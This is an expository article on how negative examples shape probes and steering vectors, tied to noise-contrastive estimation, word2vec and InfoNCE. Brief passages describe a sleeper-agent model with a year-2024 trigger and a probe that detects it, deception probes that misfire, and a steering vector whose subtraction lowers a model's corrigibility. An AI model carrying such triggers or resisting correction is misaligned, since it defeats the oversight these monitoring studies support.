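# What negative-sampling theory says about probes and steering vectors

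## How probes and steering vectors are made by comparison

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that reads a property of the input, such as its sentiment, from a neural network's internal states. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to those states to change the network's behaviour. Researchers usually make both by comparison. They run the network on examples that show the property (the positive set) and examples that do not (the negative set), then look for what separates the two.

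To find a direction for positive sentiment, one can compare "This film is wonderful" with either "This film is awful" or "This film lasts two hours". Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, who give this example in *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026), call the first comparison bipolar and the second unipolar. Plainer names are opposite contrast and absence contrast. The two comparisons pick out different things. The sentences about the wonderful film and the awful film both pass judgement but differ in the verdict. The sentence about running time passes no judgement, so a direction drawn from that comparison may have as much to do with opinion in general as with praise.

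### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the network computes a vector for each token, often several thousand numbers long, called the activation. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the mechanisms inside neural networks, writes the activation at a given layer as the token's initial encoding plus everything the earlier layers have added to it. Because the stream is a sum, an experimenter can add another term to it.

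An activation with d numbers is a point in a space of d dimensions, and a concept may correspond to a direction in that space. This is the linear representation hypothesis. In its full form it treats an activation h as a weighted sum of feature directions,

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where φ₁ might be the direction for positive sentiment and α₁ the amount of it in this particular input. If that is right, the dot product of h with φ₁ gives a rough measure of how positive the input is, and adding a multiple of φ₁ to h makes the network treat the input as more positive than it was.

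The linear representation hypothesis is only partly true. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) separate a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version has clear counterexamples, such as the circle in which GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week. Film-review sentiment, however, is represented as a direction. Even where a direction exists, an experimenter can miss it by training a probe on the wrong distinction. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish black stones from white ones reached 62 to 75% accuracy, while those trained to distinguish "my" stones from "your" stones reached 99%.

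### Four recipes

The first method trains a classifier. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) used example pictures to define concepts for image networks. To get a vector for "striped", an analyst collects photographs of striped objects as the positive set and random photographs as the negative set, records the network's activations for both at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to tell them apart. The classifier computes a score w·h + b for each activation h, and its boundary is where the score is zero. The vector w, which is perpendicular to the boundary, is the concept activation vector. A linear probe on a language model works the same way, with text instead of pictures.

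Kim and colleagues point out that a classifier of this kind always returns a vector, even for a randomly chosen set of images. They therefore retrained against fresh batches of random negatives, typically 500 times, and kept only the concepts that gave consistent results. This guards against meaningless vectors, but less so against vectors that represent something other than their label. For example, when they used a vector learned from pictures of chief executives to sort photographs of stripes, the top three were pinstripes, presumably because the vector partly reflected the executives' suits.

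*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes Activation Addition, a method that needs no training. The experimenter runs the model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", records the activations at the same layer for each, subtracts the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, and multiplies the difference by a chosen coefficient. The experimenter then adds the resulting steering vector to the activations at the start of the next prompt. Given "I hate you because", the unsteered model called the other person disgusting. With the vector added, it continued, "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

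A second vector in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* is made by subtracting the activations for a blank space from those for the prompt "weddings". Adding it at the best layer of GPT-2-XL raised the share of wedding-related completions from about 2% to more than 90%. This vector contrasts a concept with its absence, whereas Love minus Hate contrasts a concept with its opposite, but both are computed by the same subtraction. The method's weakness is that each vector comes from a single pair of prompts, so it captures any difference between them, including accidents of wording.

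Contrastive Activation Addition dilutes such accidents by averaging over hundreds of pairs. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built theirs from multiple-choice questions. One question tells the model that its developers would like it to speak in more slang and asks whether it consents, with (A) for yes and (B) for no. To get a vector for corrigibility, meaning readiness to accept correction, they took the question followed by "A" as the positive example and the same question followed by "B" as the negative one. They recorded the activation at the answer letter and computed

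v = (1/N) Σᵢ (h₊ᵢ − h₋ᵢ)

where h₊ᵢ and h₋ᵢ are the activations for the positive and negative member of pair i, and N is the number of pairs.

A matched pair is two examples built to differ, as far as possible, only in the property. Subtracting their activations removes much of what the two share, such as the topic and phrasing of the question. The answer letter remains because it differs within every pair, and Panickssery and colleagues note that activations in this format always separate by letter. The letter averages out only if the answer showing the behaviour is "A" about as often as "B".

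The average of the pair differences equals the difference between the two averages, so the same formula works without pairs:

δ = μ₊ − μ₋

This is the difference in means, where μ₊ is the mean activation of the positive set and μ₋ is that of the negative set. In a two-dimensional example, the first coordinate measures how favourable a sentence is, and the second is 1 if the sentence expresses an opinion and 0 if it does not. The wonderful film is at (1, 1), the awful film at (−1, 1) and the two-hour film at (0, 0). The opposite contrast subtracts the awful film from the wonderful one and gives (2, 0), which is favourability alone. The absence contrast subtracts the two-hour film instead and gives (1, 1), which is favourability and opinion in equal parts. Along this second direction, the awful film scores −1 + 1 = 0, the same as the two-hour film. This may do no harm to someone who only wants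 to find praise, but steering with this vector pushes the model towards voicing opinions as well as towards liking films.

In the last recipe, from *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) take the first principal component of the same pair differences, which is the direction along which the differences vary most. To capture a function such as honesty, they place the same reply after two prompts, an experimental prompt that calls for the function and a reference prompt that does not. They flip the sign of every second difference before computing the component.

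The method depends on the sign flip. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, observe that if every pair differed by the same vector, the unflipped differences would not vary and there would be no first principal component. With alternating signs, half the differences point one way and half the other, so the largest variation lies along the shared vector, unless the pairs vary even more in some other respect. When Im and Li tried the different methods on a Llama chat model, the principal component for corrigibility was nearly perpendicular to the direction in which the positive and negative examples differed. Steering with it gave 68% accuracy on multiple-choice corrigibility questions, compared with 82% for a classifier's vector and 90% for the mean difference. The mean difference did best on all seven behaviours they tested.

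They also prove that adding the mean difference to every negative activation brings the activations closer to their positive partners, in average squared distance, than adding any other single vector. This holds for any set of pairs, including badly chosen ones, so the result shows how to summarise a contrast but not which contrast to choose.

### Detecting and steering

To detect a property, one takes the dot product of the direction with a new activation and reads the result as a score. A monitor raises an alarm when the score passes some threshold. To steer, one adds the direction to the activation:

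h′ = h + βδ

The number β sets the strength of the steering, and a negative β reverses its direction. Panickssery and colleagues added their vectors at every token after the user's prompt. In Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the corrigibility vector raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Steering worked less well for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The average probability of the sycophantic answer was 0.63 without steering, 0.60 with the vector added and 0.56 with it subtracted.

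Doubling a vector's length doubles what steering adds to the model's activations, but it does not change how a probe ranks examples by score. Im and Li show in an idealised example that a classifier can find roughly the right direction and still return a vector much too short to steer with.

### Where the negatives come from

In practice researchers draw their negatives from five main sources.

- Random inputs: the arbitrary photographs that Kim and colleagues set against striped objects.
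- Neutral text, in which the property does not arise. "This film lasts two hours" is one case, and the blank space set against "weddings" is an extreme one.
- The opposite of the property, as with the awful film, the prompt "Hate", or the answer that refuses to be changed.
- The same text under another instruction. This is the method of Zou and colleagues for functions, and it is common in work on deception. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe deception probes trained on a contrasting pair of instructions, and report that such probes also fire on responses that are not deceptive.
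- Look-alike cases, or hard negatives, which resemble the positives in most respects. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, wanted to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, and included harmless requests that closely resemble attacks. Defensive security work supplies many of these.

The negatives a researcher uses, whatever their source, are a sample from a wider population of possible negatives, called the negative distribution. The sources also overlap. An opposite can be part of a matched pair or come from an unrelated text, and a look-alike can be a sentence written for the purpose or one taken from ordinary traffic.

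Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLexSteer*, show how much work it can take to make a careful look-alike. To build a vector that distinguishes "bank" from "treasury", they give the model short lists of clues, as in a guessing game. The positive list, for "bank", might be money, finance, teller, account, and the negative list, for "treasury", might be money, finance, bonds, reserve. The shared clues keep the subject the same, and the others separate the two words. They reject any pair of lists that differ in length by more than two tokens, because the vector could otherwise reflect the difference in length. About 130 of every 500 candidate pairs pass this and several other filters.

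They warn that positive and negative prompts often differ in length, syntax, vocabulary, answer format or task framing, and that the extracted direction may encode any of these differences. A confound is a feature that varies with the property in the training data but isn't the property itself. If every sentence of praise in the positive set ended in an exclamation mark and no negative did, the difference in means would include a direction for exclamation marks, and nothing in the formula would reveal the error.

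### Measuring separation

The usual measure of how well a direction separates two sets is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 1 means every positive outranks every negative, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value below 0.5 means negatives outrank positives more often than the reverse.

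Suppose a probe gives three positives scores of 9, 7 and 4, and three negatives scores of 6, 3 and 1. The positive scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 4 against 6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. If harder negatives that score 8, 6 and 5 replace the original ones, the positive scores higher in only five pairs and the AUROC falls to 0.56, although the probe and the positives haven't changed. An AUROC therefore describes a probe together with a particular set of negatives, and two AUROCs are comparable only if their negatives are comparable.

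A high AUROC also doesn't establish what a direction represents. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave normally until a trigger, such as the year 2024, appears in its prompt. The detector was the difference in means between the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes" and the same question followed by "no". It picked out triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. MacDiarmid and colleagues explained that triggered and untriggered inputs lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them. The detector is therefore useful as an alarm for this model, but its success is weak evidence that the direction represents danger.

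### Contrastive learning and the choice of negatives

Contrastive learning, a branch of machine learning, has a developed theory of comparison sets. In its simplest form, it trains a classifier to tell real examples from examples drawn from a noise distribution, which is that field's name for the negative distribution. The classifier has to learn whatever distinguishes the data from that particular noise. In noise-contrastive estimation, a classic method of this type, the experimenter knows the formula for the noise distribution and can use it to cancel the noise out of the result. Nobody has such a formula for sentences like "This film lasts two hours", so it is an open question how much of the theory carries over to probes and steering vectors. The answer matters for choosing negative examples that yield a direction that tracks the intended property rather than something that merely accompanies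 it.

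## Why the noise distribution cancels out in noise-contrastive estimation

Noise-contrastive estimation is a way to learn a probability distribution from samples of it. Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012), in *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics*, designed it for models that give only relative probabilities. Such a model might make one image a thousand times as probable as another without giving the probability of either. To get actual probabilities, we have to divide the model's outputs by their total over every possible image. This total is called the partition function, and calculating it usually takes far too much computation.

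Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a model, picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable. It fails if the model's total probability isn't fixed at one, because scaling every value up makes any data look more probable. Gutmann and Hyvärinen avoid this by generating noise samples from a distribution whose formula they know, then training a classifier to tell the data (the positive set) from the noise (the negative set). Scaling every value up no longer helps, because the classifier would then mistake noise for data.

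### From odds to densities

Let p_data(x) be the probability density of the data at a point x, p_noise(x) the density of the noise there, and ν the number of noise samples per data sample. If someone pools the two sets and draws a point x, Bayes' rule gives the odds that it came from the data:

P(data | x) / P(noise | x) = p_data(x) / (ν p_noise(x))

In logarithms, the best classifier's log-odds are

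log p_data(x) − log(ν p_noise(x))

These odds depend on both the data density and the noise density. Suppose the data density at some point is 0.3 and ν is 1. If the noise density there is 0.1, the best classifier gives odds of 3 to 1 that the point is data. If the noise density is 0.6 instead, the odds are 1 to 2. Anyone who knows the noise density can multiply the odds by it to recover the data density, since 3 × 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.6 both equal 0.3.

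Gutmann and Hyvärinen undo it in advance by building the noise formula into the classifier. If p_θ(x) is a model of the data with adjustable parameters θ, the classifier's log-odds are

F(x; θ) = log p_θ(x) − log(ν p_noise(x))

Training can change only the first term of F. The classifier matches the best possible log-odds if and only if p_θ equals p_data. Changing the noise distribution shifts the second term of F and the best log-odds by the same amount, so the solution for θ doesn't change.

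The training itself is ordinary logistic regression. It maximises

J(θ) = (average of log P_θ(data | x) over the data) + ν × (average of log P_θ(noise | x) over the noise)

Gutmann and Hyvärinen treat the partition function as another parameter. They write log p_θ(x) as the log of the unnormalized model plus a constant c, and fit c together with the model's other parameters.

They prove that with unlimited data and a fully flexible model, J has a single maximum, at the data distribution, provided the noise density is above zero wherever the data density is. The condition is needed because if all the data were positive numbers and all the noise negative, a classifier could separate them by sign without learning how the positive numbers are distributed. Gaussian noise always meets the condition because its density is never zero.

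For a model with a fixed number of parameters, they prove that the estimate converges to the true parameters as the sample grows (consistency). The proof requires the noise to cover the data and the model family to contain the true distribution, along with technical conditions much like those for maximum likelihood. They checked the result on 500 random five-dimensional Gaussians, treating the partition function as unknown. The error shrank steadily as the sample grew. It stayed clearly above the error of maximum likelihood with one noise sample per data sample, but came close to it with ten.

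### What the noise still affects

With unlimited data, noise-contrastive estimation gives the same answer under different noise distributions, but with a thousand samples, one choice of noise may give a much less accurate estimate than another. *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think* (Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvärinen, 2022) analyses this difference in precision.

Their analysis uses the Fisher score g(x), the rate at which log p_θ(x) changes as the parameters move away from their true values. For a Gaussian with unknown mean θ and variance 1, the log density is −(x − θ)²/2 plus a constant, so the score is x − θ. The score is zero at the centre, where shifting the bell curve slightly sideways barely changes its height, and its magnitude grows towards the tails. Points where the score is larger in magnitude carry more information about the parameter.

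For a large total of T samples, data and noise together, the mean squared error is

MSE = ((ν + 1)/T) · tr( I⁻¹ − ((ν + 1)/ν) I⁻¹ m mᵀ I⁻¹ )

Here m is the average of w(x) g(x) over the data, I is the average of w(x) g(x) g(x)ᵀ, and tr adds up the errors of the separate parameters. The weight is

w(x) = ν p_noise(x) / (p_data(x) + ν p_noise(x))

which is the probability of noise under the best classifier. The noise distribution enters the error only through this weight. Where there is almost no noise, w is close to zero, and the data points there add almost nothing to I, however large their score. A small I means a large error. So data points that are too easy to classify are wasted.

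The simplest case is noise with the same distribution as the data. Then w equals ν/(1 + ν) everywhere, m is zero because the score averages to zero, and the error is 1 + 1/ν times that of maximum likelihood on the same data. This factor is 2 when ν is 1 and 1.1 when ν is 10. With many samples, maximum likelihood reaches the Cramér–Rao bound, the lowest squared error possible for an unbiased estimator.

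Noise-contrastive estimation can learn θ even when the best classifier does no better than chance. A wrong θ produces log-odds that differ from chance, which increases the loss, and only the true θ avoids this increase.

If computation is no constraint, more noise samples are always better. Gutmann and Hyvärinen prove that the error stops depending on the choice of noise distribution as ν, the ratio of noise samples to data samples, grows without limit. In simulations with four mixed signals, raising ν from 1 to 10 cut the squared error in the estimated mixture by 53% on average, and raising it from 10 to 100 cut the error by a further 18%. They also found that ν had to rise with the number of dimensions. In tests with up to 80 dimensions, setting ν between half the number of dimensions and the full number kept the error to about two to four times that of maximum likelihood.

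If the computing budget instead fixes the total number of samples T, each noise sample takes the place of a data sample. Chehab and colleagues show that the error is then proportional to (ν + 1)²/ν when noise and data share a distribution. This error is smallest at ν = 1 and about three times as large at ν = 10.

### The best noise for a Gaussian

If noise that is too easy to spot teaches little, the ideal noise would seem to be a perfect imitation of the data. Generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce fakes that another cannot detect, work towards just that. Chehab and colleagues show that for estimating parameters, imitation is close to the best choice but is not the best. With one unknown parameter, the optimal noise is

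p_noise(x) ∝ p_data(x) · |g(x)|

With several parameters, the size of I_F⁻¹ g(x) replaces |g(x)|, where I_F is the Fisher information, the average of g(x) g(x)ᵀ over the data. They prove this in the limit where nearly all the samples are noise (ν → ∞) and in the limit where the noise distribution approaches the data distribution. In the first limit, the choice of noise affects the error only through a small term proportional to the integral of g² p_data²/p_noise. Minimizing that integral, with p_noise constrained to integrate to one, gives the formula.

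The optimal noise for estimating the mean of a Gaussian centred on zero with variance 1 has a density proportional to |x| times the Gaussian's density. It is zero at the centre, where the data are densest, and peaks one standard deviation to either side.

If the unknown is the variance θ, the score is proportional to x² − θ. The optimal noise density then falls to zero at one standard deviation from the centre and is concentrated in the middle and the tails, a shape no Gaussian has. Chehab and colleagues searched numerically for the best Gaussian noise at ν = 1 and found that it had 3.84 times the data's variance, or almost twice its standard deviation.

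The gain from optimal noise is small, however. For the mean, the formulas in the limit of many noise samples imply that it removes about 36% of the excess error over maximum likelihood. With a hundred noise samples per data sample, that excess is only about 1%, so optimal noise reduces the error by about a third of a percentage point. It is also hard to use, because calculating it requires the score at the true parameters, which are what the experimenter is trying to find.

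In the opposite limit, where nearly all the samples are data (ν → 0), Chehab and colleagues conjecture that the best noise is concentrated entirely on isolated points. The noise would be at √2 or −√2 for estimating the mean of a standard Gaussian, and at √5, −√5 or any mixture of the two for estimating its variance. Their argument is heuristic, and such noise violates the condition that noise must cover the data, but the results of their numerical searches matched the conjecture. At ν = 1, which neither the theorem nor the conjecture covers, the best noise they found looked broadly similar to both limits.

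Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvärinen (2023), in *Optimizing the Noise in Self-Supervised Learning*, prove that noise identical to the data is best in one case, when only the normalising constant is unknown. This fits the formula above, because the score for the logarithm of that constant is −1 everywhere, so weighting by its size changes nothing. *A unified approach for estimation of unnormalized models via Stein operators* (2026) also treats the data distribution as the ideal noise, and links the choice to an estimator by Uehara and colleagues. As Chehab and colleagues explain, that estimator reuses the data sample as the noise sample and estimates the noise density from it, whereas Chehab and colleagues' own formula is for noise drawn independently from a known distribution.

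They also connect the formula to hard negatives. One existing definition counts a negative as hard if it produces a large gradient in the classifier. On their analysis, the ideal negatives would be distributed like the data but with extra weight on points that produce large gradients. This is a limited reason to use hard negatives, because in noise-contrastive estimation they make the estimate more precise but don't change the quantity being estimated.

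### The density chasm

Noise that lies far from the data fails badly in practice, even though in theory it only has to cover the data. When the two are far apart, a classifier can be almost perfectly accurate and still estimate the density ratio p_data/p_noise poorly. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann, 2020) calls this problem the density chasm. For a similar reason, the sleeper-agent detector's high AUROC was weak evidence about its direction.

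Rhodes and colleagues measure the gap by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p_data/p_noise) over the data, in nats. They found that estimates became unreliable above about 20 nats. Two Gaussians of variance 1 have a divergence of 20 nats when their centres are 6.3 standard deviations apart, and in high-dimensional data the divergence can easily reach hundreds of nats.

To find the cause, they set up a problem in which almost nothing could go wrong. They drew the data from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of one millionth and the noise from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. The model was correct and had one unknown parameter, which they found by trying values on a grid, so training could not get stuck. With 10,000 samples from each distribution, the estimate was still far from the true value. The noise distribution formally covers the data, but 10,000 noise samples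 will usually include none within two of the data's standard deviations of the centre. Over the range they tested, the sample size had to grow exponentially for the error to fall linearly.

The same failure occurred on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, where each fitted model was scored in bits per dimension (lower is better). A Gaussian fitted to the images scored 2.01. With that Gaussian as the noise, noise-contrastive estimation produced a model that scored between 1.96 and 2.01, so it had learned almost nothing beyond the noise. With a much better imitation of the data as the noise, itself scoring 1.12, the resulting model scored about 1.1, even though in theory the target is the same for both kinds of noise.

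Liu, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) show in *Analyzing and Improving the Optimization Landscape of Noise-Contrastive Estimation* that training can fail even with unlimited data. They take data and noise to be Gaussians with variance 1 and centres a distance R apart. If training starts with the model equal to the noise, the loss starts at log 2, or about 0.69. The lowest possible loss is between half and twice exp(−R²/8), which for R = 10 is a few millionths. The loss surface is almost flat around that minimum, because its curvature shrinks at the same exponential rate as R grows. An estimate off by half a standard deviation raises the loss by roughly a hundred-thousandth.

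Gradient descent takes steps in proportion to the slope, so it barely moves on a surface this flat. Liu and colleagues prove that, with standard step sizes, both gradient descent and Newton's method, which also uses the curvature, need exponentially many steps to get near the answer. Gutmann, Kleinegesse and Rhodes (2022), in *Statistical applications of contrastive learning*, plot the same flattening for two ten-dimensional Gaussians of different widths.

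### Ways across the chasm

The remedy of Rhodes and colleagues is to divide one easy comparison into several harder ones. They blend data samples with noise samples in increasing proportions to create intermediate distributions p₁, p₂ and so on, train a classifier between each neighbouring pair, and multiply the results:

p_data/p_noise = (p_data/p₁) × (p₁/p₂) × … × (p_last/p_noise)

The intermediate terms cancel. On the narrow-Gaussian problem, this method did better with 100 samples than the single comparison did with 100,000. On MNIST with Gaussian noise, it lowered the score to between 1.35 and 1.39.

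Liu and colleagues keep the single comparison but change the training in two ways. First, they give every step a fixed length, whatever the slope. This works for the Gaussian example because the slope and the curvature shrink by the same exponential factor, which cancels when one divides by the slope's size. Second, they replace the logistic loss with an exponential one, for which they prove that the number of steps grows only polynomially across a broad class of distributions. Fixed-length steps clearly beat ordinary gradient descent on Gaussians and on MNIST. But the exponential loss can be numerically unstable when the distributions are far apart, and Chehab and colleagues cite a proof by Uehara and colleagues that the logistic loss gives the lowest error when samples are plentiful.

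Later papers propose other fixes. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) replaces a chain of two-way classifiers with a single multi-class classifier. *"Noisier" Noise Contrastive Estimation is (Almost) Maximum Likelihood* (2024) scales up the noise term, which aligns the training gradient with that of maximum likelihood and takes little extra computation. *Diffusion Secant Alignment for Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) is one of several methods that replace the chain of separate steps with a continuous path from one distribution to the other.

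In October 2026, *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields* still listed the chasm as a reason for needing intermediate distributions. *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios* (2026) points out a drawback of these distributions, which is that each classifier trains on samples from its own part of the path but is applied to points from elsewhere in the final calculation. Rhodes and colleagues had also noticed this mismatch, but saw no harm from it in their experiments.

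### Assumptions behind the cancellation

The convergence results apply as the number of samples goes to infinity, and the chasm shows how many samples it can take to get close to that limit. *Contrastive Bayesian Inference for Unnormalized Models* (2026), which develops a Bayesian version of the method, also derives its guarantees for a growing number of samples, with the noise distribution and ν fixed.

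The results also assume that the model family contains the true distribution. If it does not, the noise can change the fitted values even with unlimited data. Suppose outcome A has probability 0.6 and outcome B has probability 0.2, but the model has to give both the same value. With ν = 1 and noise that falls on A and B equally often, the fitted value is 0.40, the average of the two. If the noise has probability 0.7 on A and 0.1 on B, the fitted value rises to 0.51. Swapping those noise probabilities lowers it to 0.30. A correct model could match both outcomes under any of these noise distributions, but this model must be wrong about at least one, and the noise affects which error increases the loss more.

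Finally, the experimenter has to know the noise density. Odds of 3 to 1 and 1 to 2 gave the same data density of 0.3 only because we could multiply them by the noise densities, 0.1 and 0.6. Without those densities, the classifier gives only a density ratio, which changes whenever the noise does. Anyone training a probe is limited to this ratio because they have no formula for the density of their negatives.

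## When the negatives become part of what is learned

Word2vec learns a vector for every word in a large body of text by predicting which words appear near each other. Computing an exact probability for a nearby word requires a sum over the whole vocabulary, often between 100,000 and 10 million words. Noise-contrastive estimation avoids that sum, but it uses the probabilities of the noise words. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) knew those probabilities but left them out, because they wanted good vectors and didn't need exact probabilities. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* calls this simplified method negative sampling.

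Let w be a word, c a word seen near it (its context), and s(w, c) the dot product of their vectors. The function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns this score into a probability. For each real pair, training maximises

log σ(s(w, c)) + log σ(−s(w, c₁)) + … + log σ(−s(w, c_k))

where c₁ to c_k are noise words that the program draws at random. The first term raises the score of the real pair, and the others lower the scores of the noise pairs.

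### What the word vectors measure

In 2014, Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out which scores this training aims for. Let p(w, c) be the share of all word-context pairs in the text that consist of w and c, p(w) the share that involve w, and p_noise(c) the chance that a noise draw produces c. Per pair of text, the real examples of (w, c) contribute p(w, c) log σ(s) to the total, and the noise examples contribute k p(w) p_noise(c) log σ(−s). The total is highest where the two forces on s balance:

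p(w, c) σ(−s) = k p(w) p_noise(c) σ(s)

Since σ(s)/σ(−s) equals eˢ, the best score is

s = log [ p(w, c) / (p(w) p_noise(c)) ] − log k

Levy and Goldberg assumed that the noise follows ordinary word frequencies, so p_noise(c) = p(c). The first term is then the pointwise mutual information of the two words, which is the logarithm of how many times more often they occur together than by chance. For word vectors trained with noise-contrastive estimation, the same method gives the logarithm of a conditional probability minus log k, with no noise term.

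The ratio in the formula equals p(c | w)/p_noise(c). Suppose "cold" makes up 2% of the words near "ice" and k is 1. If the noise produces "cold" 1% of the time, the ratio is 2 and the best score is log 2, or 0.69, so training draws the two vectors towards each other. If the text stays the same but the noise produces "cold" 4% of the time, the ratio is 0.5 and the best score is −0.69, so training pushes them apart. A larger k would lower both scores by the same amount.

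For word vectors, this dependence on the noise is useful. The word "the" is common near "ice", but also near almost every other word, so dividing by its overall frequency removes most of its influence. Mikolov and colleagues tested their vectors on analogies such as "Germany is to Berlin as France is to what?" With five noise words per real one, vectors trained with negative sampling got 59% right, and those trained with noise-contrastive estimation got 53%.

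In practice, word2vec draws noise words in proportion to their frequency raised to the power 3/4, so a word a hundred times as common as another is drawn only about 32 times as often. Mikolov and colleagues tried several distributions, and this one clearly beat both natural frequencies and equal ones on every task.

With the 3/4 power in the formula, the best score becomes, apart from a constant, the pointwise mutual information plus a quarter of log p(c). A context word a hundred times rarer than another therefore loses about 1.15 points relative to it. This compensates for pointwise mutual information's known tendency to exaggerate the importance of rare words. Levy and Goldberg report that making the same change directly in a table of word statistics, without drawing any noise, has similar effects. That suggests the 3/4 power works at least partly by changing the target, and not just by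 making training more efficient.

The exponent came from trial and error. *Improving Word Representations* (Jiao, King and Lyu, 2019) argues that it is not the best choice and derives a distribution that adapts to the text.

Levy and Goldberg's formula also assumes that the vectors have enough dimensions for every pair of words to reach its best score independently. Real vectors can't fit every pair this well. Even with 1,000 dimensions and k = 1, the trained vectors fell 7.4% short of the best possible value of the objective. Training favours pairs that occur often in the text or in the noise, so the noise affects both the best score for each pair and how much an error on that pair counts.

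### InfoNCE

InfoNCE, the loss behind much of modern contrastive learning, works like a line-up. In van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, a network hears part of a recording, y, and has to pick its true continuation out of N candidates. One candidate comes from p(x | y), the distribution of real continuations, and the others are negatives. If f(x, y) is the positive score the network gives to candidate x, the loss is

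−log [ f(x⁺, y) / (f(x₁, y) + … + f(x_N, y)) ]

where x⁺ is the true continuation. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a given candidate is the true one is proportional to p(x | y)/p_neg(x), where p_neg is the distribution of the negatives. The best score is therefore

f(x, y) = C(y) · p(x | y) / p_neg(x)

and C(y) can be any positive number, because it cancels when the loss divides one score by the sum of all of them. The number of negatives does not appear in the formula, but their distribution does.

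Work from 2025 and 2026 confirms this reading and corrects a claim often made with it. In *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) prove that for any pair of distributions, the loss reaches its minimum only when the scores are proportional to the density ratio. If two continuations of the same recording score 8 and 4, the first has twice the density ratio of the second. Scores for different recordings can't be compared this way because the constant of proportionality, C(y), may differ between recordings.

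Ryu and colleagues reject the claim that InfoNCE measures mutual information, the average amount that y reveals about x. Researchers had often used the loss to estimate it because the loss gives a lower bound. They show that this bound stays too low for any finite number of candidates. When the true value is 2 bits, the bound can't exceed 1.19 bits with four candidates or 1.93 with sixty-four. They fix the problem by also training on line-ups that contain no true continuation, which determines C(y). This gave much better estimates of mutual information but no improvement on later tasks that used the learned representations. They conclude that the benefit of contrastive learning comes from the structure of the density ratio.

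More negatives still make learning more reliable. *Statistical Consistency and Generalization of Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) derives error bounds that shrink as the number of negatives grows, until they reach a minimum set by the number of positive examples. It also proves that minimising the contrastive loss leads to the best possible ranking by a measure like the AUROC. Both results take the negative distribution as given.

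Some models that people already use also estimate the density ratio. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, produces scores that estimate how much more probable an image is given a caption than in the training data as a whole, up to a factor that depends on the caption. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues, 2025) used one CLIP model's scores for "A photo of pets" to weight the training images of a second model. Partway through training, the second model was 2 to 8 percentage points more accurate at recognising pets than one trained without the weights.

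### Negatives that are secretly positives

Contrastive learning usually has no labels, so some of its negatives are really positives. SimCLR, a standard method for images, makes a positive pair from two altered versions of one photograph, using changes such as cropping and recolouring. The other photographs in the batch serve as negatives. If the photographs show ten equally common kinds of object, about one negative in ten shows the same kind as the anchor, the photograph the others are compared with.

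With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, such false negatives compress the scores but don't reorder them. Let τ be the share of random draws that are secretly positives, p⁺ and p⁻ the densities of positives and true negatives, and r = p⁺(x)/p⁻(x) the ratio one would like to learn. The random draws have density τp⁺ + (1 − τ)p⁻, so the ratio that training aims for is

r / (τr + 1 − τ)

The resulting ratio rises with the true ratio r but never exceeds 1/τ. With τ = 0.1, true ratios of 100 and 1,000 become 9.2 and 9.9, which are hard for a model trained on limited data to distinguish.

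Chuang, Robinson and colleagues (2020), in *Debiased Contrastive Learning*, remove the false negatives by subtraction. Let f(x) be the embedding, the vector that the network assigns to image x. The InfoNCE loss depends on the negatives through the average of e^(f(x)·f(x′)) over the negatives x′. Call this average A for random draws, A⁺ for positives and A⁻ for true negatives. Since A = τA⁺ + (1 − τ)A⁻,

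A⁻ = (A − τA⁺) / (1 − τ)

If τ is 0.1, A is 1.5 and A⁺ is 6, then A⁻ is 1.0, so a third of the apparent similarity to the negatives came from hidden positives. The debiased loss uses A⁻ in place of A:

−log [ e^(f(x)·f(x⁺)) / (e^(f(x)·f(x⁺)) + N A⁻) ]

where N is now the number of negatives. A floor under A⁻ keeps sampling error from making it negative.

The correction raised SimCLR's accuracy by 4.26 percentage points on STL10, a set of photographs in ten classes. On ImageNet-100, which has a hundred classes and therefore far fewer false negatives, accuracy rose from 73.6% to 74.6% with a related method. Sentence vectors improved on four of six tasks. The experimenter has to estimate or tune τ, and the theory behind the correction assumes that all classes are about equally common.

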